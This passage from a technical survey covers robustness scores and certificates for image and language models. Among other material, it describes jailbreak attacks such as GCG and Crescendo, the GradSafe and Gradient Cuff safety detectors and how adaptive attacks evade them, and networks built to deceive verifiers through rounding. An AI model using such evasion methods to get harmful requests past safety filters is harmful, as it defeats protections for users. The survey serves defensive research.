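| Product of layer spectral norms | −0.15 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Probability margin on unaltered images | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.32 |

The first five measures, which all use an attack, predict much better than the last three, which use none. Larger plain gradient norms go with lower robustness, as expected, but the relationship is weak and disappears among networks trained for the same number of steps. The correlation more than doubles when the gradient is measured on images altered by PGD, but anyone with enough compute to run PGD could instead count how often the attack succeeds.

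The relationship in the last row is the opposite of the one found for individual inputs. Although images with larger margins are usually more robust within one model, models with a larger average margin on unaltered training images tend to be slightly less robust than other models. Kim and colleagues measured margins in probabilities rather than logits, but the scale of the scores affects both. A score that works well for triaging inputs can therefore work badly for choosing a model.

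### Differences between training methods

A high correlation over a mixed collection of models can come entirely from differences between groups of models. Suppose four undefended networks have almost no accuracy under attack, four adversarially trained ones have about 50%, and a score separates the two groups perfectly but orders the networks within each group at random. The score orders all 16 pairs from different groups correctly and, on average, half of the 12 pairs from the same group. Kendall's τ then averages 16/28 ≈ 0.57, although the score is useless for choosing among the four robust networks.

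The second measure in the table above, how far the weights can move before the network's accuracy on attacked images drops sharply, behaves similarly. Its τ is 0.61 over all networks but averages only 0.08 when the number of attack steps is fixed. That average covers two groups, with one step and ten, and they differ so much that τ must be positive in one and negative in the other. Kim and colleagues found that the measure mostly distinguishes robust networks from non-robust ones. The local Lipschitz estimate has a weaker overall τ of −0.40, but its τ has the same sign in both groups.

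Similarly, certified accuracy ranked Chiron and colleagues' closely related networks in the same order as attacks did, but it ranked Han and Kim's differently trained networks in a different order.

The averages in these comparisons also don't show how often a measure fails. Kim and colleagues changed one training setting at a time and computed τ for each resulting set of networks. For the input-gradient norm, τ averaged −0.74 when only the number of attack steps changed, but −0.09 when only early stopping did. Because the results varied so much between sets, Kim and colleagues concluded that no measure was reliable across all of them. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024), which studies a different measure, also describes finding a reliable measure as a challenge.

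Researchers who study ordinary generalisation, without attacks, have found the same problem. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures and found that none ranked models correctly across all the training conditions it considered, and that averaging correlations had hidden these failures. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of such measures, proposes testing them by making small changes to the optimiser or the stopping rule. These changes usually have little effect on a network's performance, so a measure that captures the cause of good performance should also stay nearly constant. A similar test for vulnerability scores would involve retraining a model with slightly different settings and checking that the score changes only when the attack results do.

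### Changing the perturbation size or the norm

Changing the perturbation size moves the threshold between vulnerable and robust inputs but doesn't change their order by robust radius. Ngnawé and colleagues confirmed for two networks that the logit margin still separates the two groups well at different sizes, although one group becomes too small for a good test below 2/255 and above 16/255.

The ranking of models by accuracy can change with perturbation size. In Ngnawé and colleagues' collection, one ResNet-50 correctly classifies 87.0% of unaltered images and 49.3% under attack at 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained differently gets 80.2% and 51.1%, so it overtakes the ResNet-50 somewhere between 0 and 8/255. A score that gives each model one number can't reproduce both rankings.

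Model rankings change little when the perturbation sizes are close together. Li and colleagues compared AutoAttack's rankings of CIFAR-10 models at ℓ2 sizes of 0.3 and 0.7 and found a Spearman correlation of 0.95. If the comparison covered their 17 models, a typical model moved by about one and a half places. That is enough to change which model ranks first, but a model near the top would rarely fall to the bottom.

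Changing the norm can reorder inputs as well as models, since each norm has its own radius. The ranking of training methods may be more stable. Five of the methods that Ngnawé and colleagues tested have both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 version with the same architecture, and their order by accuracy under attack is the same at 8/255 in ℓ∞ as at 0.5 in ℓ2. But each network was attacked in the norm it was trained for, so this doesn't show that a network trained for one norm would keep its rank under the other.

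The robustness of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can depend heavily on the kind of change an attacker is allowed to make. Demontis and colleagues found that small ℓ2 changes transferred from other models easily fooled forests trained on handwritten digits. One tree split on whether a single pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack alters almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere in most trees. The forests were much more robust on malware data, where an ℓ1 limit allowed the attack to change only a few features, though the norm may not be the only reason because the data also differed. A forest's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient score would miss the weakness to ℓ2 attacks.

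Mao and colleagues found that the success of attacks transferred to the commercial services was much more closely related to their ℓ2 size than to their ℓ∞ size. Attacks with the same ℓ∞ size transferred better when their ℓ2 size was larger, and those with a large ℓ∞ size but a small ℓ2 size could transfer poorly. A ranking at a fixed ℓ∞ size can therefore miss differences in ℓ2 size that affect whether transferred attacks succeed.

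## Scores for language models and text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only replace, delete or insert whole tokens, so no change to the text is as small as brightening a pixel by 1/255. The model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers that the later layers compute with. Researchers therefore take gradients with respect to the embeddings.

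### Gradients between words

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding e. To first order, replacing that token with one whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by g·(e′ − e). The gradient's dual norm matters for images because an attacker can move in the worst direction, but in text the only useful directions are those that lead to another token.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token is at (0, 0), the loss gradient g is (3, 4), and the only other tokens are at (4, −3) and (−1, 0). Its norm is 5, but the two replacements change the loss by about 0 and −3, so neither helps the attacker.

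Replacing a token also changes the embedding by a large amount, so the first-order estimate can be poor even for a real token. GCG, a common automated attack, allows for this. The version used in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model to see which works best.

The gaps between token embeddings also limit certified radii in embedding space. If the nearest other token is at distance 1, a certified radius of 0.3 doesn't cover any replacement. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that such certificates typically cover no edits at all. Inserting a token also changes the number of vectors, so the ℓp distance between the old and new texts isn't defined.

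The definition of a successful attack also changes. Attackers of a chat model usually want a harmful or wrong answer, and they often use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model's safety training should prevent. Kumar and colleagues note that such an attacker need not keep the change small or hidden, and may add more text than the original request contained. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) add in *Gradient Cuff* that a model may refuse a harmful prompt once and answer it the next time, because it samples its answers at random. A prompt therefore has a probability of success, and there may be no sharp boundary between success and failure for a robust radius to measure the distance to.

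### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention layers. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights are the softmax of dot products between the tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this standard design has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

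The problem arises because a dot product multiplies one token by another, so the layer's sensitivity to one token depends on how far apart the others are. Softmax doesn't cause it, since its Lipschitz constant is only ½, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* corrects from the value of 1 given in earlier work.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, with weights given by the softmax of their products. The first token's product with every token is 0, so all the weights are equal and its output is the average, 0. Raising the first token slightly shifts weight from −s to s, and the average moves further if s is larger. The slope of the first output with respect to the first token is

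(1 + 2s²) / 3

which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It has no upper limit.

Limiting the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but its value depends on the limit. In the example, a range ten times as wide makes the slope about a hundred times as steep. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that limiting the inputs is a minor restriction in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. The resulting constant is finite but may still be large.

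Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih also changed the layer to base its attention weights on the squared distance between tokens and to use the same weight matrix for both sides of the comparison. The changed layer has a proven Lipschitz bound for input values of any size, but the bound grows with the length of the text. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million multiplies it by about 2.4 in ℓ∞ and about 73 in ℓ2.

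### Transformers trained with a Lipschitz bound

A bounded attention layer is only one part of a transformer, and the bounds of successive layers multiply. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained whole transformers with a proven Lipschitz bound. They scaled down the attention dot products, removed the normalisation layers, replaced each residual connection with a weighted average, and limited the norm of the weight matrices after every training step. The last column below shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

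| Parameters | Text | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million | Internet | 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million | Internet | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 145 million | Internet | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| 145 million | Internet | none | 39.4% |

The Shakespeare result isn't comparable with the others because both the text and the model are different. Among the larger models, the one with a bound of 10 is right about half as often as the one without a bound. Matching the unbounded model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

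A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a security guarantee, because dividing any realistic logit margin by it gives a radius far smaller than the distance between any two tokens. The true constant is probably much lower, since the largest internal value that Newhouse and colleagues saw in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unbounded one. But a certificate has to use a proven bound, not a likely value.

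Newhouse and colleagues cap the root-mean-square size of each embedding at 1, so two tokens can be up to 2 apart. Even with the bound of 10, replacing one token could therefore change the logits by up to 20 in the same units. Their evidence on attacks comes from image classifiers. Two small CIFAR-10 networks had the same 45% accuracy but bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, and the one with the lower bound was more robust as the ℓ2 perturbations grew. That result agrees with earlier work on images, but it doesn't show that a bounded language model would resist jailbreaks.

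### Certificates that count edits

Since small distances in embedding space don't correspond to edits, other certificates use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

*RS-Del* (2023) adapted randomized smoothing to this distance by replacing the Gaussian noise used for images with random token deletions. The smoothed classifier deletes each token with probability d, classifies the remaining tokens, repeats this many times and takes a vote. *CERT-ED* (2024) extended the method to text classifiers with more than two classes.

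The certificate covers substitutions and insertions as well as deletions, because two similar texts often leave the same remainder. Suppose an attacker substitutes r tokens. With probability dʳ, the method deletes all r of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original. The winning class's share of the vote, p, can therefore fall by at most 1 − dʳ, and the answer is safe as long as

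p − (1 − dʳ) > ½

Ignoring sampling error, this gives the following certificates for a text of 200 tokens.

| Deletion rate | Tokens left on average | Substitutions certified, p = 1 | Substitutions certified, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| 99% | 2 | 68 | 50 |

To get a large certificate, the classifier must recognise the class from only a few words. This may be possible when the class is the topic of a news article, but it is much harder when the class depends on a single word such as "not". Like Gaussian smoothing, the method also runs the classifier many times for each input.

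Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words before accuracy suffers, so Huang and colleagues make the deletion rate depend on length. On four language tasks, they report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A few more certified substitutions can produce an increase of this size. With 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, going from five certified substitutions to ten multiplies the number of covered texts by about 10³⁰.

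### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues certify that adding tokens to a harmful prompt won't get it past a safety filter, which is closer to what a chat service needs. Their procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the prompt in every allowed way, runs the filter on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds no more than the permitted number of tokens, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt, so the procedure flags the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

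The number of filter checks needed to cover up to six added tokens depends on where those tokens can appear.

| Position of the added tokens | Prompt of 20 tokens | Prompt of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 | 286 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 | about 18 million |

With a small trained classifier as the filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a block of up to 30 added tokens and 28 seconds to cover six scattered ones. When the added tokens were at the end, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but without a guarantee.

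The procedure certified 92% of harmful prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with the small classifier. These figures are the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, so they don't change with the number of added tokens. A filter that flagged everything would also score 100%. Accuracy on safe prompts therefore matters just as much. It can fall because a single false alarm among many checks blocks a prompt. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the procedure would block 19% of safe prompts.

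Kumar and colleagues found a much lower rate. With Llama 2 and up to 20 tokens added at the end, 97% of safe prompts passed, but ChatGPT had written those prompts. Hu and colleagues tested erase-and-check on questions from real users, with the protected model as its own filter, and it rejected almost all of them. Both the prompts and the filter set-up differed, so it isn't clear which caused the rejections.

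The certificate also covers only added tokens. It does not apply if an attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, or if the filter misses the harmful prompt in its original form.

### Gradient scores that flag harmful prompts

Other researchers use gradients to detect harmful prompts without a certificate. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, pair each prompt with the answer "Sure" and compute the gradient of the model's loss on that answer. They take this gradient with respect to the model's weights, so unlike the scores in earlier sections it doesn't measure sensitivity to the input at all. GradSafe works in three steps:

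1. Compute the gradients for two harmful and two safe example prompts.
2. Keep the rows and columns of the weight matrices where the harmful prompts' gradients point in similar directions and the safe prompts' gradients don't.
3. Score a new prompt by the average cosine similarity between its gradient and the harmful examples' gradient on those rows and columns, and flag it if the score exceeds 0.25.

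On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that superficially resemble them, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts. Its precision of 85.6% implies that it also flagged about 32 (13%) of the safe ones. On ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, it caught 67% of the unsafe prompts, and about a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe. Llama Guard, a model trained for this task, caught 40% on ToxicChat with similar precision.

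GradSafe's score depends on the model's safety training. On a version of Llama 2 without that training, its average precision on XSTest fell from 0.94 to 0.57, compared with about 0.44 for random guessing. Xie and colleagues suggest that the shared gradient pattern arises because answering "Sure" to a harmful prompt conflicts with the model's alignment.

Hu and colleagues' detector, Gradient Cuff, is closer to the input-gradient scores. It first samples ten answers to the prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals, which it recognises by stock phrases. If the prompt passes, Gradient Cuff adds ten random vectors to the embeddings, one at a time, and samples ten more answers for each. It uses the changes in the refusal rate to estimate that rate's gradient, and rejects the prompt if the gradient norm is large. The procedure samples up to 110 answers per prompt.

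Hu and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests disguised by six kinds of jailbreak, and on 100 ordinary questions.

| Model | Caught by refusals alone | Caught with the gradient step | False alarms with the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The second step clearly helps, but it may not measure only the gradient. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, whatever small vector is added. Two refusal rates estimated from ten answers each will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. Gradient Cuff divides this difference by a step size of 0.02, which gives an apparent slope of about 10 when the true slope is zero. A prompt that the model always answers produces no such noise. The score could therefore be detecting prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, which is useful for flagging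 but isn't the same as measuring steepness.

### How the detectors held up

*SoK* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreak defences, tested both detectors on Llama-3-8B against nine attacks. On average, 64% of jailbreak prompts got past GradSafe and 27% got past Gradient Cuff. Gradient Cuff had a false-alarm rate of 8.3% on one set of ordinary instructions, the highest of the tested defences. It also had one of the longest delays.

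In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to conversations in which the harmful intent is spread over several messages. They scored the user's messages individually or in groups of up to three and kept the highest score. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing attacks from harmless conversations. Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and escalates. The table includes only the 149 Crescendo conversations in which the attack succeeded.

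| Attacks and model | Harmless conversations | Single messages | Groups of up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic | – | 0.98 |
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | Real | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Real | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5-7B | Real | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The detector looked nearly perfect or mediocre depending on which harmless conversations it was tested on. The synthetic conversations were short, polished chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. A threshold that flagged 9% of them flagged 91% of the real harmless conversations. Even when tested on single messages with a new threshold, GradSafe caught only 51% of the human-written attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

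None of these attackers had tried to evade the gradient scores. When Hu and colleagues adapted one attack to Gradient Cuff, the detector's detection rate on Vicuna fell from 69% to 36%, though the rate changed little for five other combinations of attack and model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that GradSafe was ineffective against an attack adapted to its score.

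### Predicting which attacks succeed

Flagging a suspicious prompt differs from measuring how vulnerable a model is to it. A blunt request for something harmful is highly suspicious, but a well-trained model will nearly always refuse it. A carefully disguised request may look harmless and succeed. A detector should flag both, but a vulnerability score should rank the disguised request far above the blunt one.

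A direct test of whether a score predicts attack success would compute it for many harmful requests, attack each with the same effort, and compare the scores with the results, similar to Ngnawé and colleagues' work on images. It could also rank many models by embedding sensitivity and compare the ranking with how often attacks on them succeed. There is little evidence of this kind for language models. The studies of GradSafe and Gradient Cuff mostly compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the scores separate successful attacks from failed ones.

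The *SoK* benchmark reports both how many prompts each detector stopped and how many attacks succeeded, which allows a rough check of whether the detectors stop the attacks that would have worked. Of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected online, 78 worked on Llama-3-8B with no detector. GradSafe stopped 401 of the 1,000, but 77 attacks still succeeded. If its flags had been unrelated to success, it would have stopped about 31 of the 78. Almost all the prompts it flagged seem to be ones that the model would have refused anyway. Gradient Cuff cut the successes from 78 to 16, but it stopped 94% of all the prompts.

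The data from Sheta and colleagues are consistent with this. In 51 cases Crescendo crashed, and they kept only the original harmful request. Adding these requests to the 149 successful attacks raises the single-message AUROC from 0.50 to 0.59, which implies an AUROC of about 0.83 for the plain requests alone. GradSafe therefore scored the plain requests as much more suspicious than the conversations that produced harmful answers.

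## Why a valid score can still mislead a security decision

A certified radius shows only how stable a model's answer is. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, or that the input reached the model unaltered. In the running example, moving the input from 0.2 to −3 makes the answer negative and raises the robust radius from 1.2 to 2, so the altered input could get a larger certificate than the original.

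Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that describing a certificate as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often do, assumes that someone knows the correct answer. Researchers know it when they use a labelled test set, but a deployed system has no labels. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest input with a different answer may be one that the model gets right.

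Their extreme case is a classifier that answers, say, "turtle" on 75% of its runs, whatever the image. Every image therefore gets a valid certified radius of about 0.67σ, but the classifier is correct only on images of turtles. It resembles the constant classifier that Sun and colleagues used to criticize the average certified radius.

Adversarial examples often lie near a decision boundary, so they may tend to get smaller certificates than untouched inputs. The position paper accepts that this could justify ranking inputs by risk, but calls it "only a heuristic, with no theoretical backing". It argues that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a system can act on.

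Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ε, and the input that arrives has a certified radius above ε. The original input then lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer. The certificate therefore proves that the attacker didn't change the answer, but that answer may have been wrong from the start. A missing certificate may only mean that the bound is loose, as it probably was for Han and Kim's adversarially trained networks.

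### Large certificates for manipulated inputs

The guarantee for bounded attackers doesn't protect against an attacker who makes a larger change that people still don't notice. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes could produce both a wrong answer and a large certificate. They attacked three defences based on randomized smoothing: a single network, an ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. For each model and noise level, they chose 100 ImageNet images that the defence classified correctly and certified. The attacker had full access to the model and could make ℓ2 changes of size 2 to 10.

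The attack made the ensemble misclassify nearly 100% of images at σ = 0.25, compared with about 40% for an attack from 2020. Its success rate against DensePure ranged from 30% to 100%. These figures count any misclassification. A stricter test required the defence to output and certify a class chosen by the attacker. The attack still succeeded on more than 80% of images against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, though less often at higher noise levels.

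The false answers often had certificates about as large as those of the original images, or larger. In one illustration, the certified radius was 0.40 for the original image and 1.23 for the altered one. Failed attacks could also do damage by making the network abstain. In one setting, the single network abstained on 84% of the altered images, which would be a problem for a service that has to give an answer.

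Vo and colleagues stress that the certificates remain mathematically valid. Two certified balls with different answers can't overlap, so the distance between their centres must be at least the sum of their radii. In the illustration, the radii sum to 1.63 and the attacker's change had size 4, so neither certificate was false. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a change of size 4 moves each colour value by only about 2.6/255.

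The evidence that people wouldn't notice the altered images is weaker. In a user study, participants chose the new attack's images as more natural than those of the 2020 attack 58% to 74% of the time. But participants compared altered images with each other, so the study doesn't show how often people would spot one on its own.

### What attackers gain from published certificates

An attacker can also use a certified radius to narrow the search, because no change within that radius can succeed. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps against smoothed classifiers. The table compares their certificate-guided attack with PGD.

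| Dataset and noise level | Success, PGD | Success, guided | Median ℓ2 change, PGD | Median ℓ2 change, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 91% | 90% | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, σ = 1 | 99% | 97% | 2.62 | 2.23 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 92% | 91% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 99% | 96% | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 82% | 63% | 2.05 | 1.14 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 91% | 52% | 3.42 | 1.43 |

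The ImageNet medians cover only successful attacks, so they may exaggerate the guided attack's large gains. The guided attack succeeded on far fewer ImageNet images, and those may have been the easier ones. Comparing each change with the image's certified radius removes part of this bias. On that measure, the guided attack's changes were 7% to 27% smaller than PGD's across the six settings. The guided attack was also faster, taking 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, compared with 2.2 seconds for PGD.

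None of these attacks broke a certificate, since every successful change lay outside the original certified ball. Defenders can also use the results to narrow down the robust radius. On CIFAR-10, the guided attack's changes were typically only 56% larger than the certified radius, so the robust radius must lie between the two.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates confidential. They recommend releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate a hidden radius. An attacker could still train a substitute model and compute certificates for that. The guided attack also outperformed the others when it used an estimate of σ. They didn't test how well secrecy works as a defence.

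Keeping the certified radius secret also does nothing against an attacker who has the model itself. Secrecy makes most sense for an online service, where withholding the radius for each input does little harm to ordinary users. Auditors still need to see the certificates, and the service can publish certified accuracy for a whole test set without revealing the radius of any customer's input. Since the measured advantage is modest, an operator shouldn't treat secrecy as a substitute for a more robust model.

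### Changes outside the certified ball

A certificate covers changes up to a given size in one norm, but an attacker can choose another kind of change. Moving an object slightly or adding a small sticker can cause a very large change to the image in the usual norms. The table gives examples for a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Move a black–white edge across the whole image by one pixel | 9.8 | 1 |
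| Turn a black 5 × 5 patch white | 8.7 | 1 |

Cohen and colleagues' certified ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 are all below 1, so they cover none of these changes. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues showed that rotations and shifts could make the best image classifiers of the time misclassify images. They also found that gradient-based methods couldn't reliably find the worst rotation or shift, so a gradient score may also be a poor guide to this weakness.

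Even switching between norms can remove most of the protection. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) compared CIFAR-10 models trained for certified robustness to either ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 or ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. The model trained for ℓ∞ was certifiably robust to the ℓ2 changes on only 6.0% of images, and the model trained for ℓ2 was not certifiably robust to the ℓ∞ changes on any.

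Neither ball contains the other. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single number by the full 0.5, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit, while an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every number by 8/255, for a total ℓ2 size of 1.7. The low scores don't prove that attacks would succeed on all the other images, because loose bounds may be part of the reason the scores are low. But someone who read only the matching certificate would greatly overestimate the provable protection against the other attack.

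Training a model to resist one kind of change can also conflict with training it to resist another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simple task in which one input feature is highly informative and the rest are weak. A model that relies on the informative feature can resist ℓ∞ noise but fails if a shift moves that feature elsewhere in the image, while a model that ignores it can resist shifts but is vulnerable to noise that overwhelms the weak features. Real images are more complicated, so the proof shows that a conflict is possible, not that every image classifier must have one.

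A certified ball can also be so large that it includes inputs with a different correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST classifier with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits, for example by turning a 3 into a 5. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered automatically and on only 12% of those altered by hand. Where the certificate held, the classifier's prediction could not change, so it was wrong whenever the alteration had changed the correct label.

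The limit of 0.4 is unusually large. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the digits apart. Most certified radii for colour photographs are far smaller, so this problem is less pressing there. A larger radius is an improvement only if the changes within it don't change the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the more robust models disagreed with people more often on these altered digits, so a ranking by certified radius would have favoured the models that made this mistake most often.

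### When rounding breaks the proof

Proofs of robustness usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the subtraction is done first. Rounding can affect both the network's scores and the certifier's calculation of the certified radius.

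In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for inputs just inside the certified radius where the network's answer changed. If the proofs were exact, the figures below would all be zero, apart from the small error that randomized smoothing allows.

| Certificate and model | Attacks that succeeded inside the radius |
|---|---|
| Exact formula, random linear classifiers | About 50% |
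| Exact formula, linear digit classifiers | Up to 23.24% |
| β-CROWN, digit network with one hidden neuron | 2.6% |
| Integer-programming solver, ordinary digit network | 15.83% |
| Randomized smoothing, digit classifier | Up to 21.11% |

In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the computed size of the change is within the radius, but the computer rounds that size too. When Jin and colleagues used a strict upper limit on the true size, success fell to about 5% for the random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% for the linear digit classifiers. They didn't apply the stricter test to neural networks. Many of the violations also matter little in practice. For one digit, the error in the radius was in the 13th decimal place.

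Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius may not be enough, because the size of the rounding error depends on the data and the number of operations. In a linear classifier built with very large input values, the error reached about 1,000. Rounded interval arithmetic is safer. It replaces each number with a range that contains the exact value, rounds the ends outwards after each operation, and uses the lower end of the final range as the radius. This cut the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

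Randomized smoothing has a different problem, because adding noise to a number and rounding the result can leave traces of the original number. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that detects these traces. Standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around one input, although the answer was different about 0.82 away. Their repair removes the traces by drawing noisy inputs already rounded to the levels used in digital images. The certified radius for that input then fell to a valid 0.6.

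The repair adds almost no computing time for images. With the same noise reused across images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Certified accuracy on an ordinary network changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the original certificates for such networks were probably close to correct, but proving this requires the repaired method.

#### Networks built to deceive a verifier

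A more serious failure occurs when an attacker supplies the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the computer's calculations. One had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had 0.11% accuracy when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten, on the same graphics card and software.

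They tested eight verifiers, some in more than one configuration. All eight detected the easiest of the three networks that depended on calculation order, but none detected the hardest of the three or the network that depended on precision. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, though it could in another.

Szász and colleagues offer no working fix. They say a verifier could give a sound result if the deployed system always performed its calculations in the same order and the verifier followed that order with the same precision and rounding rules. This is difficult to arrange on hardware that runs many calculations in parallel, because the order can vary between runs.

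Certifiers have since closed part of this gap. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier with a machine-checked proof of its code, which rules out rounding errors in the certifier's own calculation, but the certifier still assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that this certifier issued false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search of the certified test images found none.

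That changed when Murray tampered with the weights. The altered networks add a huge number in one layer and subtract it in the next, which makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The search then found false certificates at the usual radii for 24 handwritten digits, 204 clothing images and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9% of the certified ones).

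Murray's repair adds a rounding allowance E to the usual Lipschitz check, so the certifier approves an answer only if

margin > L · ε + E

Here L limits how fast the margin can change, and E limits how far rounding can move it anywhere in the ball. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Its stricter test had little effect on five of six models but reduced the share of certified CIFAR-10 images by 27.2 percentage points. Measuring the network's rounding errors in advance reversed over half of the loss in images that were both correctly classified and certified. In 64-bit arithmetic, the new certifier caused no such loss.

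For a network that its own developers trained in the normal way, rounding is a minor concern compared with attacks outside the certified ball. Rounding matters much more when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, who could choose weights that exploit rounding errors to obtain false certificates.

### Comparison with software severity scores

Teams that rank software flaws usually consider more than the size of the change an attack needs. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security association FIRST maintains, gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires and whether another person has to take part. It also reflects the harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

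The robust radius has no direct counterpart in this list. A larger change may be easier to notice, but it isn't always harder to make. Someone who uploads their own image can alter it freely, and if no person looks at the image, a visible change has no downside for the attacker. The radius also has to be interpreted in context. The position paper notes that a radius of 2 could cover every other sample in one dataset and none in another. The paper also cites the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's risk framework for AI, which both call for continuous monitoring of many kinds of risk.

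Suppose a company runs two image classifiers. One sorts photographs into albums on a user's phone, and the other checks identity documents on a public website.

| | Photo sorter | Document checker |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ℓ2 robust radius | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Attacker's position | Logged in to the phone | Anywhere on the internet |
| Complexity of the attack | High | Low |
| Harm | A photo goes into the wrong album | A forged document passes |
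| CVSS 3.1 base score | 2.5 | 7.5 |

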